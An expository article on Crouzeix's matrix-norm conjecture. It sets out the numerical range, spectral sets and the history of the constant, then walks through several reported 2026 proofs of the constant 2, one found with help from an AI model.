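# What follows from the 2026 proof of Crouzeix's conjecture

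## The theorem and the terms it uses

Crouzeix's conjecture is a statement in matrix analysis about how large a polynomial of a matrix can be. The French mathematician Michel Crouzeix proposed it in 2004. It became a theorem in the summer of 2026, when Jin Shanmu, a neurosurgery resident in Beijing, proved it with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. For every square matrix A with complex entries and every polynomial p,

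‖p(A)‖ ≤ 2 · max |p(z)|, with the maximum over all z in W(A).

The left side is the norm of a matrix, which measures how much the matrix can stretch a vector. On the right, p is an ordinary function of one complex variable, and W(A), the numerical range of A, is a convex region of the complex plane. The factor 2 is the same for matrices of every size and polynomials of every degree.

People want such a bound because many computations apply a function to a matrix. The solution of the differential equation y′ = Ay is the matrix exponential e^(tA) applied to the starting values. An iterative method that multiplies its error by A at each step has multiplied it by Aᵏ after k steps. In both cases, people want to know how large the result can get, preferably before computing it, because A may have millions of rows. The theorem lets them look instead for the maximum of |e^(tz)| or |zᵏ| on a region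 of the plane, which is a calculus problem. In her seminar slides *Crouzeix's Conjecture*, Greenbaum (2009) traced the motivation to L. N. Trefethen's question, "Where in the complex plane does a matrix live?" She also quoted Peter Lax as saying that Crouzeix's proposed inequality would be "astounding" if true.

### Norms and functions of a matrix

The spectral norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can multiply a vector's Euclidean length, that is, the maximum of ‖Ax‖ over all x of length 1. An error of size ε in x becomes an error of at most ‖A‖ε in Ax.

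To form p(A), put A in place of the variable and multiply the constant term by the identity matrix I. If p(z) = z² − 3z + 5, then p(A) = A² − 3A + 5I. Holomorphic functions, those with a complex derivative, need a little more. Suppose f is holomorphic on a region that contains the eigenvalues of A. Then

f(A) = (1/2πi) ∮ f(z)(zI − A)⁻¹ dz,

where the integral runs once around the eigenvalues, inside that region. This is Cauchy's integral formula with the matrix (zI − A)⁻¹, the resolvent, in the place where the number 1/(z − a) usually stands. For polynomials it agrees with plain substitution, and for the exponential it agrees with the power series.

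Most matrices allow a shortcut. If A has a full set of eigenvectors, put them into the columns of a matrix X and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, so that A = XΛX⁻¹. Then f(A) = X f(Λ) X⁻¹, where f(Λ) just has the numbers f(λ) on its diagonal, and it follows that

‖f(A)‖ ≤ κ(X) · max |f(λ)| over the eigenvalues λ, with κ(X) = ‖X‖·‖X⁻¹‖.

The condition number κ(X) is large when the eigenvectors are nearly linearly dependent. Its smallest possible value is 1, which orthonormal eigenvectors achieve. A matrix with an orthonormal basis of eigenvectors is called normal, and real symmetric matrices and unitary matrices are examples. For a normal matrix the bound is an equality, so ‖f(A)‖ equals the largest |f(λ)| over the eigenvalues λ. Bickel, Gorkin and colleagues (2020), in *Crouzeix's Conjecture and Related Problems*, observed that Crouzeix's inequality follows immediately from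 the bound when κ(X) ≤ 2, because the eigenvalues always lie in W(A).

### Why eigenvalues are not enough

For other matrices, the eigenvalues can be nearly useless for estimating the norm. The 2×2 matrix (0 t; 0 0), where the semicolon separates the rows, has norm |t|, but both of its eigenvalues are 0 whatever t is. With p(z) = z, a bound of the form "K times the largest |p(λ)|" would require |t| ≤ K·0, which is false for every K unless t = 0.

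This can also happen to matrices with a full set of eigenvectors. The matrix A = (0.9 100; 0 0.8) has two different eigenvalues, both below 1, so its powers eventually shrink to zero. But the top right entry of Aᵏ is 1000·(0.9ᵏ − 0.8ᵏ), so the norm first climbs from about 100 to about 269 at k = 6, where the largest eigenvalue of Aᵏ is only 0.53. The norm does not fall below 1 until k = 66. The two eigenvectors are about a thousandth of a radian from being parallel, and κ(X) is about 2,000.

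Greenbaum makes the same distinction in her slides. Eigenvalues determine whether ‖Aᵏ‖ and ‖e^(tA)‖ tend to zero, but not how they behave before then. That earlier behaviour may be what matters in a computation with rounding errors, or in a physical system that breaks when pushed too far. Eigenvalues are even less informative for GMRES, a standard iterative solver for linear systems. Greenbaum, Pták and Strakoš showed in 1996 that any convergence behaviour possible for GMRES can occur with any given eigenvalues. So one needs a set that is larger than the set of eigenvalues and also depends on the eigenvectors.

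### The numerical range

The numerical range W(A) of a square matrix A is the set of all complex numbers x*Ax, where x is a vector of length 1 and x* is its conjugate transpose. It contains every eigenvalue of A, because if Ax = λx and x has length 1, then x*Ax = λx*x = λ. It is closed and bounded, and by a theorem of Toeplitz and Hausdorff from 1918 it is also convex. Convexity is not obvious, since the vectors of length 1 do not form a convex set, and the usual proof reduces it to the 2×2 case.

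If A is normal, W(A) is the convex hull of the eigenvalues, which is a polygon in general and a segment when A is real symmetric. If A is not normal, W(A) can extend beyond the hull. To draw W(A), one computes the largest eigenvalue of the Hermitian matrix ½(e^(iθ)A + e^(−iθ)A*) for angles θ from 0 to 2π. Each eigenvalue gives the position of a line that touches W(A) from one side, and together these lines outline its boundary.

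W(A) determines whether solutions of the differential equation y′ = Ay can grow at first. The derivative of ‖y‖² is 2 Re(y*Ay), so when W(A) lies in the left half-plane, every solution shrinks from the start. When W(A) extends into the right half-plane, some solutions grow at first, even if all the eigenvalues have negative real part and every solution eventually decays to zero.

The numerical radius w(A) is the largest absolute value of a point of W(A). It satisfies w(A) ≤ ‖A‖ ≤ 2w(A). The first inequality holds because |x*Ax| ≤ ‖Ax‖ when x has length 1. For the second, we can write A = H + iK with H and K Hermitian. Then x*Hx and x*Kx are the real and imaginary parts of x*Ax, so ‖H‖ and ‖K‖ are at most w(A), and the triangle inequality gives ‖A‖ ≤ 2w(A). This is Crouzeix's inequality for p(z) = z. The case p(z) = zᵏ is also old. In her slides, Greenbaum credits Berger and Pearcy (1966)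 with w(Aᵏ) ≤ w(A)ᵏ, which gives ‖Aᵏ‖ ≤ 2w(Aᵏ) ≤ 2w(A)ᵏ. In particular, if W(A) lies in the unit disk, no power of A has norm above 2. The conjecture long remained open for general polynomials, whose terms can cancel on W(A) in ways that depend on the region's shape.

A bound over W(A) gets weaker as W(A) gets larger. For the matrix (0.9 100; 0 0.8), the numerical range is very nearly a disk of radius 50, so the bound on ‖Aᵏ‖ grows without limit as k increases, while the true norms go to zero. In one of Greenbaum's plots, the eigenvalues lie within roughly 1,500 of the origin, but the numerical range is on a scale of ten million.

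### The 2×2 example that rules out a smaller constant

Setting t = 2 in the first matrix above gives A = (0 2; 0 0). For x = (x₁, x₂) of length 1, Ax = (2x₂, 0), so x*Ax is 2x₂ times the conjugate of x₁. Its absolute value is 2|x₁||x₂|, which is at most |x₁|² + |x₂|² = 1. Every value between 0 and 1 occurs, and changing the phase of x₂ rotates the product through any angle, so W(A) is the closed unit disk. But A sends (0, 1) to (2, 0), so ‖A‖ = 2. With p(z) = z, the inequality becomes 2 ≤ 2·1. The two sides are equal, so no constant below 2 can work for all matrices. Crouzeix gave this example in *Numerical range and functional calculus in Hilbert space*; other authors halve the matrix, which gives a disk of radius ½ and a norm of 1.

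For this one matrix it is even possible to prove the theorem by hand. Since A² = 0, all terms of p beyond the linear one vanish, and p(A) = p(0)I + p′(0)A. Write a = p(0) and b = p′(0). The matrix (a 2b; 0 a) has norm |b| + √(|a|² + |b|²). Suppose |p| ≤ 1 on the unit disk. The Schwarz–Pick lemma, a classical fact about holomorphic functions on a disk, gives |b| ≤ 1 − |a|². With u = |a|², the norm is then at most

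1 − u + √(1 − u + u²),

and since u² ≤ u, this is at most 2, with equality only for u = 0. The polynomials that do worst are therefore those that vanish at the eigenvalue and are as steep there as the disk allows, like p(z) = z. The argument depends on the region being a disk and the matrix being tiny. For a general matrix neither the shape of W(A) nor the worst function has a formula.

### Spectral sets and von Neumann's inequality

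Mathematicians had looked for regions of this kind long before Crouzeix, and they have a name for them. A closed set X in the plane is a K-spectral set for A if it contains the eigenvalues and

‖f(A)‖ ≤ K · max |f(z)| over z in X

for every rational function f (a quotient of two polynomials) without poles in X. When K = 1 one says simply "spectral set". John von Neumann introduced the notion, and *Spectral sets, extremal functions and exceptional matrices* (2020) lists the standard cases. The eigenvalues of a normal matrix are a spectral set for it, as the formula for f(A) showed. For any matrix with ‖A‖ ≤ 1, the closed unit disk is a spectral set, which is von Neumann's inequality of 1951:

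‖p(A)‖ ≤ max |p(z)| over |z| ≤ 1, whenever ‖A‖ ≤ 1.

In this language the 2026 theorem is that W(A) is a 2-spectral set for every A.

Greenbaum's slides include a short proof of von Neumann's inequality, whose main device, a dilation, is also used in the proof of the new theorem. Any matrix A with ‖A‖ ≤ 1 is the top left corner of a larger unitary matrix B, which can be chosen so that p(A) is the top left corner of p(B) for every polynomial p up to a chosen degree. Such a B is called a dilation of A. Since B is unitary, it is normal and all its eigenvalues lie on the unit circle, so ‖p(B)‖ is at most the maximum of |p| on that circle. A corner of a matrix never has a larger norm than the whole matrix, so ‖p(A)‖ satisfies the same bound.

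For general A, rescaling turns the unit disk into the disk of radius ‖A‖ around the origin, still with constant 1. This disk always contains W(A), so one inequality uses a larger region with constant 1 and the other uses a smaller region with constant 2. Either can give the smaller bound. An example is A = (0 2; 0 0) again, with f(z) = 1/(c − z) for a few values of c. Von Neumann's disk has radius 2 and W(A) has radius 1.

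| c | True ‖f(A)‖ | Von Neumann's bound | Bound from W(A) with constant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.59 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | none | 4.00 |

When the pole is at 4, von Neumann's inequality gives the better bound. At c = 3 the two bounds are equal. Once the pole is inside the disk of radius 2, von Neumann's inequality gives no bound, because f is unbounded on that disk. The same problem arises for the inverse matrix, where f(z) = 1/z, because the disk around the origin always contains the pole, even though W(A) may well not.

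### How the constant came down

It is not obvious that any constant works for W(A). In 1999 Bernard and François Delyon proved that each smooth, bounded convex region has a finite constant that works for every operator whose numerical range lies inside the region. Their result left open whether these constants stay bounded as the region's shape varies.

In *Bounds for Analytical Functions of Matrices*, Crouzeix (2004) studied the best constants for a given region and found explicit formulas for some 2×2 cases. He also proved the bound with constant 2 for all 2×2 matrices and conjectured the same bound for larger ones. In 2007 he proved a bound with constant 11.08 for matrices of every size and numerical ranges of every shape. An earlier manuscript of the 2007 paper has the constant 56, and a manuscript from July 2005 (Crouzeix, 2005) has 30.46. The version with 56 needed a long separate argument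 for very thin numerical ranges. A matrix A with such a range is close to a Hermitian matrix, up to a shift and a rotation, and the proof estimates how much f(A) can change when A is replaced by that nearby matrix.

The next step came ten years later, with a much shorter proof. Crouzeix and Palencia (2017), in *The numerical range as a spectral set*, showed that the best constant C for any convex region satisfies C² ≤ 2C + 1, so C ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414. Jin (2026) describes later work on lowering this bound in the introduction to his proof, *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set*. Malman and colleagues found a constant strictly below 1 + √2 for each fixed shape of numerical range, but they also constructed thin quadrilaterals for which their improved bounds approach 1 + √2. There was also a constant below 1 + √2 for each fixed matrix size. Neither result gave a single constant below 1 + √2 that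 holds for all matrices.

Numerical experiments, meanwhile, consistently suggested that the best constant was 2. Greenbaum's slides describe one way to run them. The matrix p(A) depends only on the values of p at the eigenvalues (and some derivatives, if eigenvalues repeat), so one can replace p with the function f that has the smallest maximum of |f| on W(A) among those satisfying f(A) = p(A). Once a conformal map has turned W(A) into a disk, finding f is a classical interpolation problem that can be solved with an eigenvalue computation. Finding ‖p(A)‖ greater than twice that smallest maximum would have refuted the conjecture.

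Jin's preprint, first posted on 27 July 2026, lowered the constant to 2. Within days, Lorist and Schwenninger (2026) gave a shorter proof in *A solution to Crouzeix's conjecture*. By the end of August, Luo (2026) had added two more in *Two Boundary-Certificate Proofs of the Crouzeix Theorem* and checked both in Lean 4, a program that verifies proofs step by step. The new bound is about 17 per cent lower than the 2017 one, and the 2×2 example shows that no smaller constant works for all matrices.

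Crouzeix also conjectured the value 2 for polynomials with matrix coefficients, which is a stronger claim. *A short proof of the complete Crouzeix inequality in dimension three* (2026) cites two OpenAI preprints from September 2026 on the matrix version.

### From matrices to operators, and from polynomials to other functions

The theorem also holds for bounded operators on a Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional counterpart of Euclidean space, because the constant does not depend on the size of the matrix. This matters because many of the matrices in applications approximate something infinite-dimensional, such as a differential operator.

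Crouzeix's 2007 paper contains the argument, and Jin repeats it. Let A be a bounded operator, p a polynomial of degree d, and x a vector of length 1. To compute p(A)x one only ever needs the vectors x, Ax, …, Aᵈx. They span a space M of dimension at most d + 1. Let B be the operator on M that applies A and then projects back onto M. Since Aᵏx already lies in M for k ≤ d, the projection changes nothing along the way, and p(B)x = p(A)x. Furthermore W(B) lies inside W(A), because for a vector y in M the numbers y*By and y*Ay are equal. Now B is just a matrix, so

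‖p(A)x‖ = ‖p(B)x‖ ≤ 2 · max |p| on W(B) ≤ 2 · sup |p| on W(A).

This holds for every x of length 1, which proves the inequality for A. (The supremum replaces the maximum because in infinite dimensions W(A) need not contain its boundary.) The size of B grows with the degree of p, so if the constant in the matrix theorem grew without limit as the matrices got larger, the bound would get worse as the degree rose, and the argument would not give one constant for A that works for every p.

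The theorem extends from polynomials to other functions by approximation. Let f be holomorphic on a neighbourhood of the closure of W(A). The approximation should be uniform around W(A), because a polynomial p chosen only to agree with f at the eigenvalues of a matrix, so that p(A) = f(A), may be so large elsewhere on W(A) that the bound is useless. Since a convex set has no holes, Runge's approximation theorem gives polynomials pⱼ that converge to f uniformly on a slightly larger convex set around W(A). The convergence is uniform along the contour in the Cauchy integral for f(A), so the matrices pⱼ(A) converge to f(A). The maxima of |pⱼ| also converge to the maximum of |f|, so the inequality holds for f with the same constant 2. It therefore covers the exponential and all rational functions with poles outside the closure of W(A), and the rational case makes W(A) a 2-spectral set in the sense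 defined above.

Crouzeix and Palencia note that, by Mergelyan's theorem on polynomial approximation, f only needs to be holomorphic inside the region and continuous up to its boundary.

Differential operators are usually unbounded, and polynomials are no use for them because a non-constant polynomial is unbounded on an unbounded region. In the 2007 paper, Crouzeix instead used rational functions bounded on W(A) and approximated A by bounded operators whose numerical ranges lie inside W(A). The result holds for closed, densely defined operators whose spectrum lies in W(A), with the same best constant as for matrices, now known to be 2. He applied it to the wave-type equation u″ + Au = 0, where the numerical range of A lies in a parabola y² ≤ α²x, as it does for some operators from convection–diffusion problems. The solution that starts from rest at u₀ is cos(t√A)u₀. On the parabola, the imaginary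 part of √z is at most α/2 in absolute value, so |cos(t√z)| is at most cosh(αt/2), and the operator cos(t√A) has norm at most 2·cosh(αt/2). At the time, Crouzeix knew of no other way to prove that such solutions exist.

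## How the constant 2 was proved

Jin obtained the proof by giving the problem to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public on 10 July 2026. The model ran on its own for about sixteen hours. Alex Townsend of Cornell University and Greenbaum described the work in a mid-August SIAM News article, *The Neurosurgery Resident Who Proved Crouzeix's Conjecture*, and reported that they and Crouzeix had each checked the proof. In a passage that Jason Kottke quotes on his website, they credit the AI system with "the decisive idea".

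In *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set*, Jin credits ChatGPT with choosing the points at which to evaluate a matrix-valued kernel, the step that makes the unknown terms cancel. He credits Elijah Winners with simplifying the set-up. The version of 7 August is therefore not the raw output of the run.

Jin borrowed from a prompt that OpenAI had used a few weeks earlier. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about graphs, after OpenAI told it not to give up. In Jin's version, according to *中国医生用GPT-5.6破解22年数学难题，Crouzeix本人确认正确* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the model had to work offline, send many agents down different paths, keep them from converging too early, and attack its own candidate arguments. A commentary from Washington University in St. Louis,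 *What Does the AI Proof of Crouzeix’s Conjecture Mean for Research Mathematics?*, adds that the agents had to drop any approach that only turned the conjecture into an equally hard missing lemma. It also objects to the instruction to "assume for purposes of this task that a complete affirmative proof exists", because a persistent system that may only stop at a proof could end up accepting one with a subtle gap. That worry is settled for this theorem, because several people have checked Jin's proof, others have found different proofs, and there are versions in Lean.

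Jin's formal training in mathematics stopped at the basic undergraduate courses for science students, and according to IT之家 he came across matrix analysis through research on sending ultrasound through the skull. But he was already familiar with the problem by July, having studied a closely related object in February in *Degeneracy of the Operator-Valued Poisson Kernel near the Numerical Range Boundary* (Jin, 2026).

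Emiel Lorist of Delft and Felix Schwenninger of Twente were using the same model at almost the same time. Their disclosure statement says that they used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro on 25 and 26 July to review the old arguments for 1 + √2 and look for a place to improve them. They learned of Jin's preprint on 28 July. The sessions gave them one key observation and a preliminary result, and they then developed, checked and wrote the final proof themselves. Schwenninger, who had worked on the problem for years, told ter Denge in *UT researcher cracks 20-year-old maths problem* that he and Lorist had only added the final piece of the puzzle, after Crouzeix, the PhD candidate Jens de Vries and others had filled in much of it.

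### A positive weight on the boundary

The Lorist–Schwenninger proof and Jin's both start from the tool behind the Delyons' 1999 result. Draw a smooth convex curve around W(A), just outside it, and let Ω be the region inside the curve. At a point σ of the curve, let ν be the outward normal, written as a complex number of absolute value 1. The double-layer kernel is the matrix

P(σ) = (1/π) Re[ν(σI − A)⁻¹], where Re X stands for ½(X + X*).

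This matrix is positive definite at every σ because Ω is convex and so lies on one side of the tangent line at σ. For every unit vector v, the number v*Av lies in Ω, so ν̄(σ − v*Av) has positive real part. The matrix X = ν̄(σI − A) therefore has positive definite real part. Its inverse does too, because Re(X⁻¹) = (X⁻¹)*(Re X)X⁻¹, and that inverse is ν(σI − A)⁻¹ since |ν| = 1.

P is the sum of a term from the resolvent and a term from its adjoint. Integrated along the curve with respect to arc length s, the first gives I by Cauchy's formula and the second also gives I, so the integral of P is 2I. This 2 becomes the constant in the theorem.

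Now take a function f that is holomorphic on Ω and continuous up to the boundary, with |f| ≤ 1, and average it with these weights:

Φ(f) = ½ ∫ f(σ)P(σ) ds.

The weights ½P are positive and add up to the identity, so ‖Φ(f)‖ ≤ 1, just as an ordinary weighted average of numbers in the unit disk stays in the disk. If Φ(f) were f(A), the theorem would hold with constant 1. But only the resolvent half of P reproduces f(A). The adjoint half leaves a correction, and the result is the double-layer identity

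2Φ(f) = f(A) + g(A)*, with g(z) = (1/2πi) ∮ f̄(σ)/(σ − z) dσ.

Here f̄ is the complex conjugate of f. Since f̄ is not holomorphic, g is usually a different function from f, but g is holomorphic on Ω, a fact used below.

On a disk centred at 0, the integral for the correction g leaves only the constant term of f̄, so g is the constant f̄(0) and 2Φ(f) = f(A) + f(0)I. When f(0) = 0, the correction vanishes and ‖f(A)‖ = 2‖Φ(f)‖ ≤ 2. For the extremal matrix A = (0 2; 0 0) on the unit disk, the kernel is P(σ) = (1/π)(1 σ̄; σ 1), and with f(z) = z the average Φ(f) is (0 1; 0 0), which has norm 1 and is half of A. When f(0) is not zero, or the region is not a disk, g(A) remains, and the question is how much it can increase ‖f(A)‖.

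### What one use of the identity gives

The crudest approach is the triangle inequality, ‖f(A)‖ ≤ 2 + ‖g(A)‖. Crouzeix's constant 11.08 came from bounding the second term by 9.08.

Crouzeix and Palencia made better use of convexity. At a boundary point τ, the conjugate of g(τ) is an average of f over the boundary, with each piece of the curve weighted in proportion to the angle it fills when viewed from τ. In a convex region these angles are never negative, and they add up to π. So |g| ≤ 1 on the boundary, and therefore on all of Ω. If c is the best constant for A on Ω, this bound gives ‖g(A)‖ ≤ c. The triangle inequality then gives only c ≤ 2 + c, which holds for every c.

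The way out is to multiply before estimating, which turns g(A) into part of a function of A that one can bound. Choose f so that T = f(A) has norm exactly c. Such an f exists. The adjoint of the identity is T* = 2Φ(f)* − g(A), so

T*TT*T = 2T*TΦ(f)*T − T*T g(A)T.

The left side has norm c⁴. The first term on the right has norm at most 2c³. In the second term, T g(A)T is the function f·g·f applied to A. That function is at most 1 in absolute value, so T g(A)T has norm at most c. The extra factor T* also has norm at most c, so the second term has norm at most c². Hence c⁴ ≤ 2c³ + c², and dividing by c² gives c² ≤ 2c + 1, which implies c ≤ 1 + √2.

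Jin notes in his introduction that an earlier example shows 1 + √2 to be sharp for the abstract norm estimate behind the argument, so refining these estimates could not have improved the result. Proving a smaller universal constant required information about matrices that the abstract estimate leaves out.

### The errors for all powers

Lorist and Schwenninger use the powers of f. If |f| ≤ 1 then |fⁿ| ≤ 1 as well, so there is an identity for each n:

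2Φ(fⁿ)* = T*ⁿ + gₙ(A),

where gₙ is the correction function that belongs to fⁿ. Write Eₙ for the error gₙ(A). Two properties of these errors are enough for the proof.

First, each gₙ(A) commutes with T, because gₙ(A) and f(A) are both functions of A. (This fails for functions with matrix values, so the proof does not carry over directly to them.) Second, the norms of the gₙ(A) have a bound that does not depend on n. Each gₙ(A) is defined as an integral of f̄ⁿ times the resolvent, so its norm is at most the length of the curve times the largest norm of the resolvent on the curve, divided by 2π. This bound may be very large if the curve passes close to an eigenvalue.

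The last ingredient is a dilation, the device from the proof of von Neumann's inequality. Let K be the space of square-integrable vector-valued functions on the boundary. Send each vector x to the function Vx whose value at σ is P(σ)^½x/√2. Because ½P integrates to the identity, Vx has the same length as x, that is, V is an isometry. Let Q be multiplication by f on K, which cannot lengthen anything since |f| ≤ 1. Then Φ(fⁿ) = V*QⁿV, and the errors become

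Eₙ = 2V*Q*ⁿV − T*ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3, …

If every Eₙ were zero, T would be twice a corner of Q, so its norm would be at most 2. The proof's central lemma shows that this bound still holds with nonzero errors, provided they are uniformly bounded and commute with T. The lemma does not involve numerical ranges. Lorist and Schwenninger call it a perturbation lemma for 2-dilations and also give a version with a general factor ρ in place of 2.

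### The perturbation lemma

Let c = ‖T‖ and suppose c > 1, since otherwise there is nothing to prove. Pick a vector x of length 1 that T stretches as much as possible, so that T*Tx = c²x. The proof follows the numbers

mₙ = Re(x*EₙTⁿx).

The errors Eₙ are bounded by assumption as n grows. Since T*ⁿ = 2V*Q*ⁿV − Eₙ, the powers of T are bounded too.

One more vector is needed. T* sends Tx back to c²x. On the larger space, VTx has length c, and Q* cannot make it any longer, so at best Q* could send it to cVx. Let

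u = Q*VTx − cVx

be the amount by which it misses. For the extremal 2×2 matrix with f(z) = z, u is zero.

The next step compares neighbouring terms of the sequence. Since the errors commute with T, one can pull Tⁿ to the front:

c·mₙ − mₙ₊₁ = Re(x*Tⁿ(cEₙ − Eₙ₊₁T)x).

Insert the formulas for the two errors. The part without Q is −cT*ⁿx + T*ⁿ(T*Tx), which equals c(c − 1)T*ⁿx by the choice of x. The part with Q is −2V*Q*ⁿu. Writing y for T*ⁿx, one gets

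c·mₙ − mₙ₊₁ = c(c − 1)‖y‖² − 2 Re(y*V*Q*ⁿu).

The right side is a quadratic in y with a positive leading coefficient, so it cannot fall far. The vector V*Q*ⁿu is never longer than u, whatever n is, and completing the square gives

c·mₙ − mₙ₊₁ ≥ −‖u‖²/(c(c − 1)).

The observation that V*Q*ⁿu can be controlled uniformly came out of the sessions with ChatGPT. Because the control is uniform, the same vector u works for every power.

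Now multiply the nth inequality by c^(1−n) and add them all up. On the left each mₙ after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What is left after N terms is c·m₁ − c^(1−N)·mₙ₊₁ with n = N, and the last piece tends to zero because the sequence is bounded and c > 1. On the right there is a geometric series with sum c/(c − 1). Therefore

c·m₁ ≥ −‖u‖²/(c − 1)².

This bounds m₁ from below. A bound in the other direction comes from expanding ‖u‖². The two squared lengths ‖Q*VTx‖² and ‖cVx‖² are each at most c², and the cross term contains V*Q*V, which is ½(E₁ + T*). The result is

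‖u‖² ≤ c²(2 − c) − c·m₁.

Put the lower bound for m₁ into this inequality:

‖u‖²·(1 − 1/(c − 1)²) ≤ c²(2 − c).

If c were larger than 2, then c − 1 would be larger than 1, and the left side would be nonnegative while the right side would be negative. So c ≤ 2, which proves the lemma. Applying the lemma to T = f(A) gives ‖f(A)‖ ≤ 2 for every f with |f| ≤ 1 on Ω. For a given polynomial, dividing by its maximum on Ω and then shrinking Ω to W(A) gives Crouzeix's inequality.

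### Where the gain comes from

The lemma also makes it possible to see the old constant and the new one in the same terms. Without the telescoping sum, all one knows about u is that ‖u‖² is not negative. The upper bound then becomes m₁ ≤ c(2 − c), or

c ≤ 1 + √(1 − m₁).

The bound therefore depends on how negative m₁ can be. For an extremal f, the Crouzeix–Palencia ingredients give m₁ ≥ −1. To see this, let h be any function with |h| ≤ 1 on Ω. Because T*Tx = c²x, c²·x*h(A)x equals (Tx)*(hf)(A)x, which is at most c² in absolute value, so |x*h(A)x| ≤ 1. Taking h = f·g gives |m₁| ≤ 1, and m₁ ≥ −1 gives the bound 1 + √2 again.

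The higher powers add a constraint when m₁ is negative. Suppose c = 2.2 and m₁ = −1. The formula for a single power allows this, since 2.2 is less than 1 + √2, or about 2.41. But the upper bound on ‖u‖² is 2.2²·(−0.2) + 2.2, or about 1.23, while the telescoping sum requires ‖u‖² to be at least 2.2·1.2², or about 3.17. Such a negative m₁ requires a long u, which is incompatible with a large c. The two requirements are compatible only when c is at most 2.

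Before July 2026 the natural plan was to prove m₁ ≥ 0 for extremal f and x, which Schwenninger and de Vries had shown would give the constant 2 directly from the formula above. Mashreghi and colleagues had recently proved the inequality for 2×2 matrices when Ω is the interior of W(A), but the plan could not have worked in general. Lorist and Schwenninger note that m₁ is strictly negative for some 3×3 matrices, and even for some 2×2 matrices if Ω is larger than W(A), and their lemma allows for these cases.

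They also compare their ingredients with the older papers and find that nearly all the facts were already in Crouzeix's 2007 paper. The new proof never uses |g| ≤ 1, the main discovery of 2017. It needs only some uniform bound on the errors, and Crouzeix's 2007 bound of 9.08 would be enough. However, he had not written the correction explicitly as the adjoint of a function of A, which is what makes the errors commute with T, and the isometry V is new. This fits the suggestion by Washington University in St. Louis that the conjecture was "ripe" and that nobody had searched widely enough through existing ideas. Lorist and Schwenninger name a loose precedent from another field, Esterle's proof of the zero-two law for cosine functions, in which an algebraic identity and a refined norm inequality turn a rough estimate into a sharp one.

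### Jin's argument

Jin also uses all the powers of f, but he packs them into one function. For a complex number w with |w| < 1, the function (1 + wf)/(1 − wf) has positive real part, and it expands as 1 + 2wf + 2w²f² + ⋯. Let H(w) be its average Φ. Then H(0) = I, and the real part of H(w) is positive semidefinite for every w. By the double-layer identity,

H(w) = (I − wT)⁻¹ + (wE₁* + w²E₂* + ⋯),

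where the Eₙ are the same errors as before. Jin calls this a positive-real completion: the matrix (I − wT)⁻¹ need not have positive real part, but adding a suitable function of A* gives it one.

To simplify the unknown part of H, he then replaces A by a nearby matrix B with distinct eigenvalues, sets T = f(B), and works in the eigenvector basis of B. Every function of B, including T, is diagonal in this basis, even if f takes the same value at two eigenvalues. In this basis, the unknown part of H consists of one scalar function for each eigenvector, and all of these functions are zero at w = 0.

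A function with positive real part satisfies many inequalities at once. For any points wᵢ in the unit disk and any vectors ξᵢ,

Σ ξᵢ*(H(wᵢ) + H(wⱼ)*)ξⱼ/(1 − wᵢw̄ⱼ) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs i, j. This is the Herglotz kernel, and the idea Jin credits to ChatGPT is where to sample it. For each eigenvalue λᵢ of T, take the point ½λ̄ᵢ together with a multiple of the ith basis vector, so that only the ith unknown function enters there. Then add the origin, with a vector chosen to make the coefficient of every unknown value zero. The corrections drop out completely, with no estimate of their size, and the remaining inequality contains only T.

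It is an inequality between two weighted sums, which Jin calls Gramians:

G₄ = I + T*T/4 + T*²T²/4² + ⋯ and G₂ = I + T*T/2 + T*²T²/2² + ⋯.

With Y = G₂ − G₄, the sampled inequality becomes 4Y − YG₄ − G₄Y ≥ 0, meaning the left side is positive semidefinite. Let e be a unit eigenvector of G₄ with eigenvalue α. Then 2(2 − α)·e*Ye ≥ 0. Comparing the two series term by term gives Y ≥ G₄ − I, so e*Ye ≥ α − 1. If α were above 2, e*Ye would be positive and the product would be negative, a contradiction. So no eigenvalue of G₄ exceeds 2. Since G₄ ≥ I + T*T/4, we get T*T/4 ≤ I and therefore ‖T‖ ≤ 2.

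This is tight for the extremal matrix T = (0 2; 0 0). Here T² = 0, G₄ is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, and 4Y − YG₄ − G₄Y = 0.

The proof ends with two limits, one from B back to A and one from slightly larger regions to W(A). Lorist and Schwenninger do not need the first limit because they never choose an eigenvector basis. They follow a single vector x through infinitely many powers and need a bound on the errors, though any finite bound is enough. Jin works with the whole matrix and a finite set of sample points, and he only needs the errors to be diagonal in the right basis. His version also works when the total weight on the boundary is some number larger than 2, which he uses for other kinds of region.

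### Luo's two proofs and the Lean check

Luo stays closer to Lorist and Schwenninger. Both of his proofs use the numbers mₙ and the same kind of vector x, but he derives different relations between the mₙ. He first replaces the polynomial with a function f that has the same value at A, up to scaling, and satisfies |f| = 1 on the boundary of Ω. This f is a conformal map from Ω to the unit disk followed by a finite Blaschke product, which is a product of finitely many conformal maps of the disk onto itself.

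In his first proof, f wraps the boundary of Ω around the unit circle one or more times. Luo collects the boundary points at which f has the same value and adds up their weights, which gives a positive matrix for each point of the circle. The Fourier coefficients of this family are the averages Φ(fⁿ). Testing the family on a well-chosen vector, with c = ‖f(A)‖ assumed to be greater than 2, leads to

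mₙ₊₁ ≤ c(c − 1)mₙ − (c − 1)m₁ − c(c − 2).

A sequence tends to minus infinity if it obeys this rule and its first term satisfies the constraint on m₁. But the mₙ are bounded, so c cannot exceed 2.

His second proof replaces the runaway sequence by an exact identity. For each boundary point σ and each power j, Luo forms the defect (f(σ)ʲI − f(A)ʲ)(σI − A)⁻¹. He integrates squared lengths of combinations of these defects over the boundary and obtains numbers Sⱼ ≥ 0, along with a number e > 0 from the first defect alone. When c > 1, they satisfy

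Σ Sⱼ/(2cʲ) + (c − 2)e/(2(c − 1)) = 0, summed over j = 1, 2, 3, …

If c > 2, every term on the left is at least zero and the last one is positive, so the sum cannot be zero. At c = 2 the last term is zero, but Luo shows that S₁ is positive, which rules out this case too. The second proof gives the strict inequality ‖f(A)‖ < 2 for every non-constant f of this kind, as long as W(A) lies strictly inside Ω. The inequality may no longer be strict when Ω shrinks to W(A), and it cannot be strict for the 2×2 example.

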